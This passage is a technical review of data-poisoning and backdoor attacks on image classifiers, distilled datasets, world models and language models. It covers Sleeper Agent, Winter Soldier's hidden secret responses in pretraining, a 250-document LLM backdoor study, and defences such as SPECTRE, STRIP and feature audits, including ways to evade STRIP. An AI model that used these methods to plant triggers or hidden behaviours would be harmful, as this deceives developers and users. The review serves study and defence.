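When CIFAR-10 was the hidden task in a CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy on it exceeded 97%. This looks too high, because it is more than Jha and colleagues got by training on every real CIFAR-10 image. Shi and colleagues don't say whether the test images also went through the Transporter. If they did, and each was blended with an image from its paired class, the model would have had two clues to the answer, the test image itself and the image blended with it. A real attacker couldn't supply the second clue, because they don't know the answer when they send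 the query. The second clue can't fully explain the results for hidden digits, since a model that recognises only 68% of CIFAR-10 images could not reach 98.8% from that clue alone.

### What the trajectory loss adds

Shi and colleagues tested the attack without trajectory matching, using MNIST digits hidden in CIFAR-10. They report that the hidden task worked significantly better with matching and that the original task was unaffected, but they show this only in a chart, without stating the values. The test covers only the easiest hidden task and doesn't compare matching with a simpler objective such as gradient matching. So matching seems to help, but it is unclear how much it helps on harder tasks or whether following a training path matters.

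### Unknown architectures and training algorithms

Osmosis Distillation transferred to unfamiliar architectures much better than Dao and colleagues' perturbations did. With a ResNet-18 as the attacker's model and digits hidden in CIFAR-10, the hidden task reached 98.8% on a ResNet-18 victim, 97.9% on a DenseNet-121, 97.1% on a ConvNeXt and 95.5% on a MobileNetV3. Accuracy on the original task was two to four percentage points lower on the three unfamiliar networks than on the ResNet-18.

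Shi and colleagues attribute this transfer to the disguise, because the blends contain features of digits that any network able to learn the original task will also learn. Changing the network that supplies $F$ made little difference, which fits this explanation. The victim also has no other data to learn from, which helps the attacker. Nobody has shown that the transfer extends to harder hidden tasks.

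There is less evidence about training algorithms. The attacker supposedly doesn't need to know the victim's optimiser, but nearly all the victims used Adam. The one exception was DP-SGD, a privacy method that limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds noise. Performance on both tasks collapsed under strong privacy settings and recovered under weak ones. This is little evidence of how the attack would work on a victim who uses plain SGD or a different learning rate.

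### A trigger that changes during distillation

Earlier attacks on distilled data planted backdoors instead of second tasks. Liu and colleagues first tried the obvious method of pasting a small white square onto 1% of the real images, relabelling them and distilling the result. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 69.2% of the time in one of four set-ups but at most 13.3% in the others, because distillation tends to discard the trigger.

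The stronger attack, DoorPing, keeps adjusting the trigger so that it survives distillation. In every round, the attacker changes the 2 × 2 patch to strongly activate one chosen neuron in the current network, pastes the new patch onto 1% of the real images, and updates the synthetic images with this data. The attack's success rate was above 95% in all but two set-ups, where it was 81.1% and 69.3%.

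Liu and colleagues built DoorPing on the original two-level distillation method and on gradient matching, not on trajectory matching, whose loss they say often becomes numerically undefined. The attacker has to run the distillation but doesn't need to own the data. For example, a customer might upload their own images to a distillation service run by the attacker.

How well the backdoor transferred depended on the distillation method and the network. Images made by gradient matching on a ConvNet gave the backdoor a 100% success rate on an AlexNet and a VGG-11, for all four datasets. Images made on an AlexNet gave it a success rate of only 1.7% to 32.1% on a ConvNet, although the ConvNet learned the ordinary task about as well as usual. With the two-level method, the backdoor usually failed to transfer, but often the ordinary task did too. For example, an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images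 made for a ConvNet scored 10.2% on clean images, which is no better than guessing.

### Poisoning a finished dataset

*Poisoned Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who intercepts a distilled dataset on its way to the user. This attacker has never seen the real images and doesn't know how the owner distilled them.

They first train a model on the intercepted images. Starting from random noise, they then generate five pictures per class that this model classifies confidently, and use them in place of real photographs. After adding a trigger patch to these pictures, they alter the distilled images to reduce

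$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

The first loss is low when a model assigns the triggered pictures to the target class. The second is the squared difference between the gradients of the original and altered datasets, measured as the attacker's model trains on the original one. This second loss is gradient matching along a clean trajectory. It serves the opposite purpose from FLIP's matching, since it keeps the victim close to normal training while the first loss plants the backdoor. The whole attack takes less than a minute on one graphics card.

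The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images distilled by trajectory matching, ten per class, after 100 epochs of training. The attacker's model was a ConvNet. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | Clean accuracy, original set | Clean accuracy, poisoned set | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 51.7 | 37.8 | 100 |
| AlexNet | 26.7 | 11.7 | 54.3 |
| VGG-11 | 34.4 | 25.9 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 25.7 | 20.4 | 100 |
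| ResNet-18 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 100 |

The unfamiliar networks barely work, even with the original set, which weakens Yang and colleagues' claim that the attack is effective across architectures. The ResNet-34, for example, is right only 16% of the time, which is too inaccurate to deploy. Such a model may also assign many images to the target class without any trigger, which would inflate the success rate. The extended version of the paper, *Dark Distillation* (2025), also reports that success varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 43 points on the AlexNet and 31 on the ResNet-18.

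Clean accuracy fell by 14 points even on the ConvNet. It fell by only two points with a single image per class made by gradient matching, so the drop depends heavily on the dataset.

### How common the setting is

All three attacks need victims who train on other people's distilled data, and there is little evidence that many do. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) notes a lack of real-world applications that account for all the resources distillation requires. For images, *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) compared distilled sets with small selections of real photographs. The distilled sets were competitive on small datasets, but their advantage shrank on larger ones and they took far more resources to make.

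Shi and colleagues link to two datasets on public platforms as examples of what a victim might download. Judging by their URLs, one contains ice hockey scores and the other is for distilling an image generator, which is a different technique.

The setting could become more common. *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (2026) suggests sending tiny datasets to devices with poor connections, or sharing them between sites that can't exchange the original data. In both cases the user would probably train only a small classifier on top of a pretrained network. Osmosis Distillation also targets pretrained networks, though Shi and colleagues didn't test it with most of the network frozen.

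### What a victim can check

A checksum or digital signature from the dataset's owner would expose a copy altered in transit, which is enough to stop Poisoned Distillation. It does not protect against DoorPing or Osmosis Distillation, because the attacker creates the dataset in those attacks.

Comparing accuracy with the owner's published figure would reveal a drop of 14 points but not one of 1.5. Inspecting the images by eye is less useful, because distilled images look strange even when harmless. Liu and colleagues consider DoorPing's trigger unrecognisable in the synthetic images. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) disagree in *InkDrop*, pointing to visible artefacts in earlier attacks, though they do so to promote a subtler attack of their own.

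The victim can also monitor the finished model's inputs. STRIP, a standard test, overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. It caught nearly all of DoorPing's triggered images in most set-ups. An attacker could partly evade STRIP by using a trigger from an earlier round of distillation. In one case, the backdoor with such a trigger worked 76.7% of the time and STRIP missed 59.5% of the triggered images. STRIP failed against Osmosis Distillation, which has no trigger.

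Adding real data is more promising. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the hidden task was almost unaffected until real images made up half of the training data, and it deteriorated sharply above 70%. If that share refers to the mixed training set, a CIFAR-10 victim with 500 distilled images would need about 1,200 real ones to reach 70%. Adding real images also clearly improved accuracy on the original task.

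A victim who can get that many labelled photographs may not need the distilled set. If the original dataset is public, a small selection of its real images is also easier to verify than synthetic images, which have no originals to compare against, because the victim can check every real image and label against the dataset.

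## Other ways to steer a victim toward a chosen model

Trajectory matching is one of several ways to avoid solving the attacker's two-level problem directly. Some attacks compare gradients at a single set of parameters. Others aim for a particular finished model, regardless of how training reaches it. An attacker with enough computing power can instead differentiate through the whole training run.

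| Method | What the attacker tries to match | Main cost | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory matching | Short stretches of an expert's path | Training experts, storing checkpoints, differentiating through a few steps | Data fitted to the expert's path have the same effect on the victim's path |
| Gradient matching at a fixed model | The direction of one gradient | One trained network | The direction still helps at the parameters the victim passes through |
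| Model-targeted poisoning | The final parameters | Building a target model and computing gradients on the clean data | Training ends at the target and not somewhere else |
| Differentiating the whole run | Nothing, since the attacker optimises the finished model's behaviour directly | Several full training runs for every update | The attacker can repeat the run exactly, and small changes to the data have predictable effects |

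### One gradient at one model

Geiping and colleagues designed *Witches' Brew* to make a network misclassify one chosen photograph without altering it. In their example, a luggage scanner classifies one particular suitcase as safe. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, keeping its parameters fixed throughout, and computes the gradient that the photograph would produce with a false label. The attacker then perturbs up to 1% of the training images until their average gradient points in the same direction.

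This takes little compute because the attacker differentiates through only one gradient, computed on the poisons alone. The attacker doesn't need to train experts or know the rest of the training set. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, differentiated through two training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 GPU-days, compared with less than four GPU-hours for their attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their attack succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels per pixel was enough for 80% success against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

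It may seem odd that matching one gradient at one set of parameters affects a whole training run from a different random start. Geiping and colleagues explain it with a standard argument from optimisation. Let $A$ be the attacker's loss, $a$ its gradient, $g$ the gradient the victim follows, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. If $a$ is $L$-Lipschitz, one step of length $\eta$ gives

$$A(\theta - \eta g) \;\le\; A(\theta) - \eta\, c\, \|g\|\,\|a\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 L\, \|g\|^2$$

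The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever $c$ is positive and $\eta$ is below $2c\,\|a\| / (L\,\|g\|)$. The published condition swaps the two gradient lengths, which would allow steps that overshoot. The victim doesn't have to be near any recorded path. Each step only has to lower the attacker's loss a little, which is a much weaker requirement than reaching an expert's next checkpoint.

The argument holds only if $c$ stays positive throughout training, but the attacker has ensured this for only one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine while a victim trained. It stayed positive throughout with poisoned data but turned negative after the early phase with clean data. So the effect carries over to other parameters, although the theory doesn't explain why.

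### From one photograph to a backdoor

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to backdoors. The attacker's gradient now comes from many source-class images that carry a small patch and are labelled as the target class. The patch never appears in the training data.

The basic method succeeded only 34% of the time on a ResNet-18 when the attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by up to 16 levels. Perturbing the images with the largest gradients, instead of random ones, raised this to 63%. Using random images but retraining the attacker's network on the poisoned data four times during the search gave 59%. Doing both gave 85%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. With only 50 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. On ImageNet, where the attacker altered 0.05% of the images, it succeeded 44% of the time, or 22% without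 retraining.

The gain from retraining is consistent with the argument for trajectory matching, since it shows that a single clean model poorly represents a victim that trains on poisons. Souri and colleagues update the model occasionally but don't record a training trajectory. Dao and colleagues later adopted these occasional updates too. Their gradient matching clearly outperformed their parameter matching when the victim fine-tuned a whole network on animal data.

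Both attacks transfer between architectures to some extent. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The two attacks have different goals and pixel limits, so their rows aren't comparable.

| Attack and networks used to make the poisons | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG-11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Witches' Brew*, one ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| *Witches' Brew*, two networks of each kind | 49 | 38 | 35 |
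| *Sleeper Agent*, victim's own architecture | 85.3 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| *Sleeper Agent*, one ResNet-18 | – | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| *Sleeper Agent*, only the other two architectures | 63.1 | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| *Sleeper Agent*, all three architectures | 68.5 | 67.3 | 85.4 |

The fifth row is the most useful because an attacker rarely knows the victim's architecture. An ensemble that leaves out that architecture still succeeds about half the time. Poisons that Dao and colleagues made for a single architecture almost never worked on another, so the higher figures here suggest that poor transfer is not inherent to gradient matching. But the tasks differed a lot, since Souri and colleagues used a fixed digital patch and trained victims from scratch.

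Poisons made on a VGG-11 worked on a ResNet-18 57.5% of the time, while those made on a ResNet-18 worked on a VGG-11 32.0% of the time. Results also varied with the pair of classes, from almost complete success to very little. Souri and colleagues warn against expecting the averages to hold on other datasets.

Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service they knew nothing about, using ImageNet poisons made on a ResNet-18. The attacker's label was the service's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all of them. The test allowed larger changes to the poison images, up to 32 levels per pixel, and targeted a single chosen photograph, so it shows that the attack can have some effect on an unknown system but not how often it would succeed.

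### Secret responses in language models

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient matching to language model pretraining. The poisoner publishes a dataset and wants to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The publisher invents a prompt of 256 random tokens and a random response of one to ten tokens, then writes texts that teach a model to give this response to the prompt, without including the two together in the data.

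The method starts with a finished language model and searches for a text whose gradient has a high cosine similarity with the gradient that would teach the secret response. Text can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the method replaces each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model's input is then the average of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, weighted by these probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities, and at the end the publisher samples actual tokens from them.

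To test the poisons, Bouaziz and colleagues trained new models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from different random starts. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training data, and performance on standard benchmarks did not noticeably change. A lower rate of 0.001% also worked in one test on a single secret.

The publisher detects use of the data with a binomial test. If the model has never seen the poisons, a randomly chosen response token is among its $\ell$ most likely predictions with probability $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For $n$ response tokens, the chance of at least $k$ hits is

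$$P(K \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}$$

The vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so three of four response tokens would be among the model's top 20 predictions by chance only about three times in ten billion. The test needs only the model's top predictions, which some commercial services provide, not its full list of probabilities.

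For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$. The test used four secrets with five response tokens each, and it would give this value if 17 of the 20 tokens ranked among the model's top 19 predictions. The p-value is therefore so small because random tokens are very unlikely to rank that high by chance, and the model's recall of the secrets was strong but imperfect.

The same arithmetic makes the transfer results look less impressive. On a 135-million-parameter victim, poisons made with the 135-million, 360-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models gave p-values of about $8\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-11}$, which correspond to one, two and three hits out of four. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisons from larger models work better on smaller ones, but each difference comes from a single token. The results show that poisons can transfer between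 model sizes. However, all the models came from the same family and used the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and Bouaziz and colleagues say that transfer to other tokenisers is not guaranteed.

The poisons transfer to a new random start, whereas subliminal learning between language models mostly fails when their starting parameters differ. This may be because gradient matching finds associations that several models learn. A published sample of the poisons repeats some words from the secret prompt, which would be one simple association. But texts that merely placed prompt and response tokens together did much worse on the 360-million-parameter model, with a p-value of $10^{-4}$ at best compared with $10^{-14}$ for the optimised poisons, so the optimisation must add more than this pairing of tokens.

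### Copying a language model's whole run

*Winter Soldier* matches one gradient at the end of an ordinary training run rather than a whole trajectory. Full trajectory matching on a language model would need much more compute, storage and memory. A checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 5.6 GB at the usual precision, so the roughly 4,000 checkpoints that FLIP uses would take about 22 TB. Storage is the smaller problem, since FLIP worked nearly as well with one expert, whose checkpoints would take less than 500 GB. Bouaziz and colleagues spent 128 GPU-hours on each short pretraining run at this size, so fifty experts would take 6,400 GPU-hours. Differentiating through several student steps would also multiply the memory needed.

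Restricting training to small LoRA matrices would reduce these computing requirements, as it did for TAFAP. But this would only help against victims who fine-tune an existing model in a similar way, not those who pretrain one, because pretraining changes all of a model's weights.

Discrete text is a further difficulty. FLIP rounds each soft label to one of ten classes, which weakens the attack only slightly. A poisoned text of 256 tokens requires choosing among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and a blend of several tokens may have no close equivalent among real ones. The texts Bouaziz and colleagues obtained are mostly gibberish. Trajectory matching would also require the chosen tokens to reproduce the length of the expert's step as well as its direction.

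The attacker may not need any optimisation. For comparison, *Winter Soldier* also tested putting the secret prompt and response openly in the training data, and this was the most effective method. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, each poisoned document is the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The same study found that the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the data when a victim fine-tuned a finished model.

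Optimised poisons don't obviously require less text either. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, while the optimised texts in the test with the 360-million-parameter model contained about 150,000. But the behaviours are so different that these totals are weak evidence about efficiency. Concealment is the stronger reason to optimise, since a search for the secret sequence in the training data would find nothing.

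Neither study tested whether the planted behaviour survives the later training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Survival would be just as uncertain for a trajectory-matching attack on pretraining, because the expert trajectory it matches would end before that later training begins.

### Aiming only for the end point

For a convex model, such as a linear classifier with suitable regularisation, the attacker doesn't need to control the path training takes. The loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point, so the attacker can choose the final parameters and look for data that move the minimum there.

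Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, do this one poison at a time. They train a model on the data so far, find the example on which its loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most, add that example to the training set, and repeat. Let $\theta^*$ be the target, $\theta_c$ the clean model, $D$ the clean data and $\mathcal{L}$ the total loss. After at most $T$ poisons, the attack obtains a model $\theta$ for which

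$$\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta^*; x,y)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + \mathcal{L}(\theta^*; D) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_c; D)}{\gamma\, T}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant for the target and task, and $\alpha(T)$ grows only like $\log T$ under the usual conditions on the loss and regulariser. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero as the attacker adds poisons, for any target that some training set could produce. Targets that already fit the clean data fairly well are easier to reach.

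They also derive a minimum number of poisons. Leaving out regularisation, the argument is short. If the target is the minimum on the combined data, no other model $\theta$ can have a lower total loss there. The target's disadvantage on the clean data must therefore be no larger than its advantage on the $n$ poisons, which gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta^*; D) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; D)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta^*; x,y)\big]}$$

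In one test, a linear classifier used census data to predict whether people had a high income. The attack aimed to make it misclassify a group that the clean model had classified perfectly. With 1,866 poisons, accuracy on the group fell to 0.5%. Any attack would have needed at least 1,667 poisons to produce the same classifier. The gap was wider on two-digit MNIST, where the attack used 1,737 poisons for the mildest target and at least 874 were necessary.

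These results assume a strong attacker, who knows all the training data and the training process and can add examples with any features and any labels. In the census test, the poisons amounted to about 12% of the clean training set, far more than FLIP's 2% or 3%.

### When a target is reachable

A neural network has no single minimum, but any parameters at which training comes to rest must have a gradient of zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, base their definition of reachability on this. Write $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ for the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the target parameters, and $\rho$ for the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. The target is reachable if the attacker can find poisons for which

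$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) + \rho\, g_{\text{poison}}(\theta^*) = 0$$

The clean data pull the model away from the target, and the poisons have to cancel that pull exactly. Whether they can depends on how large a gradient one example can produce. In least-squares regression there is no limit if the attacker can use arbitrarily extreme inputs, so even a tiny share of poisons can reach any target. Logistic regression is different. If $t$ is the target model's score for an example, signed so that positive means correct, the example's gradient has this component along $\theta^*$:

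$$\theta^* \cdot g = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} \;\ge\; -0.278\ldots$$

No poison can contribute more than about 0.278 in the required direction, however extreme it is. When the clean gradient's component $\theta^* \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is positive, the attacker therefore needs

$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\theta^* \cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.278}$$

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three points on a line, labelled positive, negative and positive. The best logistic classifier gives each point a two-thirds chance of being positive. An attacker who wants a classifier that gives each point a four-fifths chance needs about two poisons for every three clean examples, even though both classifiers label every point positive. An attacker who cares only about the predicted labels can use fewer poisons by choosing a less confident target that predicts the same labels.

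For neural networks, the formula gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. Lu and colleagues use a two-class version of the threshold in their main ten-class experiments because it predicts the results better. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

### Gradient cancelling, and why the victim may not arrive

Lu and colleagues find the poisons by minimising the squared length of the combined gradient, a method they call gradient cancelling. It is closely related to trajectory matching. The expert's gradient is close to zero at the end of its run, so matching one step there means making the student's gradient close to zero as well. Trajectory matching normally avoids these late checkpoints.

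A zero gradient at the target model doesn't guarantee that the victim will reach it. The target could be a maximum or a saddle point of the loss, and a tiny disturbance would then make training move away from it. Even if the target is a minimum, the network has many others. Consider a loss with two equally low minima, at −1 and +1. The gradient is zero at both, but a model that starts at −2 and takes small steps will settle at −1. The theorem covers only the gradient at the target, not the loss between the target and the victim's random starting point. Trajectory matching at least chooses data along a route, though it doesn't check whether the victim would stay at the end of it.

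Lu and colleagues took a clean ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and changed its parameters directly until accuracy had fallen by 21.7 points. They then made poisons with this model as the target and retrained from scratch. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points with poisons equal to 3% of the training set, by 18.3 points with as many poisons as clean images, and by 20.0 points at their estimated threshold of 129%. The gradual increase suggests that an attacker can do most of the damage without reaching the exact target. The experiments don't establish that the victims reached it, because models with a similar loss of accuracy can have different parameters, and for neural networks Lu and colleagues don't report how far the victim's parameters were from the target's.

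Engstrom and colleagues got much weaker results from gradient cancelling than Lu and colleagues did. In their comparison, the attack took less than one point off CIFAR-10 accuracy, although they used a similar share of poisons. One likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues allowed only valid images, whereas Lu and colleagues allowed pixel values outside the normal range in their main results on MNIST, and probably on CIFAR-10. Forcing the values back into range reduced the damage to Lu and colleagues' MNIST convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.9 points. Another possible reason is that Lu and colleagues retrained with the same random seed for every attack. If the clean model behind the target also started from that seed, the victim would have started on a path that led close to the target.

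### A target model for a planning agent

*SWAAP*, an attack on world models from *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), also starts by building a target model. A world model predicts what will happen after an action, and an agent such as a robot uses the predictions to plan. The paper considers an agent whose owner regularly fine-tunes its world model on newly recorded experience. The attacker can change some of these records, but only the state recorded after an action.

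The attacker first searches for a world model that leads the agent to plan badly while its predictions stay close to reality. This resembles training a corrupted expert, except that the attacker never uses its path. They then select the records that disagree most with the target model and alter them by gradient matching. At the pretrained parameters $\psi_0$, the altered data should produce a gradient in the same direction as

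$$\nabla_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|P_{\hat\psi}(s,a) - P_{\psi}(s,a)\big\|^2 \;\Big|_{\psi=\psi_0}$$

where $P_{\hat\psi}$ is the target's prediction of the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. An extra penalty keeps the altered records within the clean model's normal prediction error.

In the main experiments, this attack has an advantage over FLIP because the attacker knows the victim's pretrained parameters. The matched gradient is therefore correct for the first step of fine-tuning, but it becomes less reliable as the victim moves away from those parameters. Hu and colleagues report large drops in performance on several simulated control tasks and also test an attacker who doesn't know the exact parameters. Comparing this attack with one that matches several checkpoints on the way to the target would show how much the later steps matter.

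### Differentiating the whole run

Engstrom and colleagues use the exact derivative of the finished model's accuracy, which they call a metagradient, so the attacker needs no expert or target model and doesn't have to hope that similar gradients or parameters will lead to similar behaviour.

To recover the intermediate states without storing them all, the REPLAY algorithm divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then returns to the last segment, divides that into $k$ parts, and continues until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k \log_k T$ states and runs training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 4,096 steps and $k = 16$, each metagradient requires about 48 stored states and four training runs' worth of steps. The replayed steps must be identical to the originals, so the attacker fixes the batch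 order, the random crops and every other source of randomness.

Even an exact derivative may not help, because it describes only an infinitely small change to the data. Training is often so sensitive that a slightly larger change leads to a quite different model. An optimiser needs the function's gradient to change gradually. If the gradient of a function $f$ is $\beta$-Lipschitz, a gradient descent step of size $1/\beta$ lowers $f$ by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2 / 2\beta$, so the guaranteed decrease is tiny when $\beta$ is huge.

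Engstrom and colleagues estimate smoothness by training three models. Let $f(z)$ be the result of training on data $z$, and let $v$ be a direction in which to change the data. They compare the slopes over two neighbouring intervals of length $h$:

$$S = \frac{1}{h}\left|\frac{f(z+2hv)-f(z+hv)}{h} - \frac{f(z+hv)-f(z)}{h}\right|$$

For example, let $h = 0.1$. If the three results are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, both slopes are −0.1 and $S$ is zero. If the third is 1.05 instead, the slope changes from −0.1 to 0.6 and $S$ is 7, so the first slope was a poor predictor of the next result. Engstrom and colleagues use this measure to choose a training recipe with useful metagradients.

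Trajectory matching largely avoids this difficulty during the search because it differentiates through only a few training steps. But the victim's training is just as sensitive, and a low matching loss doesn't rule out the problem. An attacker who uses metagradients can see this sensitivity and adjust their own training recipe, but not the victim's. Even so, most of the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy remained when the victim used an ordinary recipe.

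Influence functions estimate the same derivative with less compute. They use the curvature of the loss around a finished model instead of replaying its training, as in the formula with the inverse matrix $H^{-1}$ that Dao and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to compute exactly. *Infusion* (2026) bases a poisoning attack on influence functions.

Engstrom and colleagues' poisoning experiment attacked only overall accuracy, so the results so far don't show whether metagradients would also be better than trajectory matching at planting a backdoor.

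## Finding and removing the poisoned data

Most methods for finding poisoned training data begin by training a model on all of it. The defender then deletes the images whose features, the numbers the network computes just before its last layer, look out of place in their class. This can work well when the attacker has pasted a trigger onto training images, because the model learns to respond strongly to it. FLIP's training images contain no trigger, and the images that Dao and colleagues perturb have correct labels and look normal, so both kinds of poison are harder to find.

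### Looking for poison inside the trained model

Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. The spectral signatures method looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. With $f_i$ for an image's features, $\bar f$ for the class average and $v$ for that direction, the image's score is

$$s_i = \big((f_i - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

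and the defender deletes the images with the highest scores. Poisons that all differ from the rest of the class in the same way stretch the class in one direction, so they tend to score high. SPECTRE, a refinement from 2021, estimates the average and spread of the features with methods that a minority of poisons can't easily distort.

Jha and colleagues tested three filters against FLIP. Two simpler ones, based on k-means clustering and principal component analysis, mostly failed. SPECTRE cut the attack's success rate to 1.7% and left clean accuracy at 91.47%, and they recommend it. (Two of FLIP's three inventors had also helped develop SPECTRE.)

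Wrong labels are hard to identify from the features of a model trained on them, because training adjusts the features to fit those labels. By the end of training, a truck labelled "deer" has features much like those of a deer.

### One check on several sets of features

In October 2026, Dey and Islam measured how much this matters. They ran the same checks on several sets of features, using FLIP attacks with 1,500 flipped labels on CIFAR-10. One check finds the 20 images with the most similar features to a given image and counts how many have a different label. If $y_i$ is the label of image $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its nearest neighbours, the score is

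$$d(i) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathbf{1}[\,y_j \ne y_i\,]$$

A dog labelled "cat" should score close to 1 if its neighbours are mostly dogs with correct labels.

Dey and Islam use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a check ranks the images. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

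When the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public vision model trained without labels, which Dey and Islam used unchanged. It scored 0.995 on features from a network with the victim's architecture trained on the correct labels. A defender with the correct labels wouldn't need an audit, but Dey and Islam included this network to check whether the victim's architecture produces poor features for the task.

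The control has an unfair advantage because it trained on the true labels of these same images and had probably memorised many of them. A control trained on other images would be a better measure of the features themselves. But the comparison still rules out the architecture as the cause of the poor result, and fitting the false labels is the obvious remaining explanation.

A second check, which Dey and Islam call a prototype audit, averages the features of all images with the same label. It then measures how much closer an image is to another class's average than to its own. With $\mu_c$ for the average of class $c$, scaled to length 1, the score is

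$$p(i) = \max_c \, f_i \cdot \mu_c - f_i \cdot \mu_{y_i}$$

Flipped images also distort these averages, so the version in the table recalculates each average after leaving out the 20% of images in the class furthest from it. The table gives average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranking from the most suspicious image, recording the share of images so far that are flipped each time a flipped one appears, and averaging these shares. A random ranking would give about 0.03 here.

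| Source of the features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned victim | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture as the victim, true labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the features matter but the choice of check hardly does. The first claim is well supported, because neither check works on the poisoned model's features. The second is too strong, because switching from neighbours to prototypes on the small DINOv2's features doubles average precision for dogs and cats.

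DINOv2's advantage is also limited to checks that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering instead looks for a separate group of images within a class, which the poisoned model creates as it learns the backdoor. Among images labelled "cat", it had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned model's features therefore contain evidence of the attack that comparing neighbouring labels doesn't find.

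### Reading the loss instead

A method that takes less compute is to look at the trained model's loss on each training image, since a false label may be harder to fit than a true one. Dey and Islam got an AUROC of 0.893 for trucks labelled as deer and 0.757 for dogs labelled as cats, both better than the neighbour check on the same model's features. But to catch 90% of the flipped labels this way, a defender would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck case and 29,393 in the dog case.

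A defender could also record each image's loss throughout training rather than only at the end. This might help detect FLIP's false labels, because victims learn its backdoor slowly, which suggests that the network fits some of those labels late. It seems less likely to find perturbed images, because their labels are correct and they should be about as easy to fit as others in their class.

### What each filter deletes

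After each audit, Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained the victim. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Audit" refers to the prototype audit that used features from the small DINOv2 model.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
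| Truck to deer | Audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

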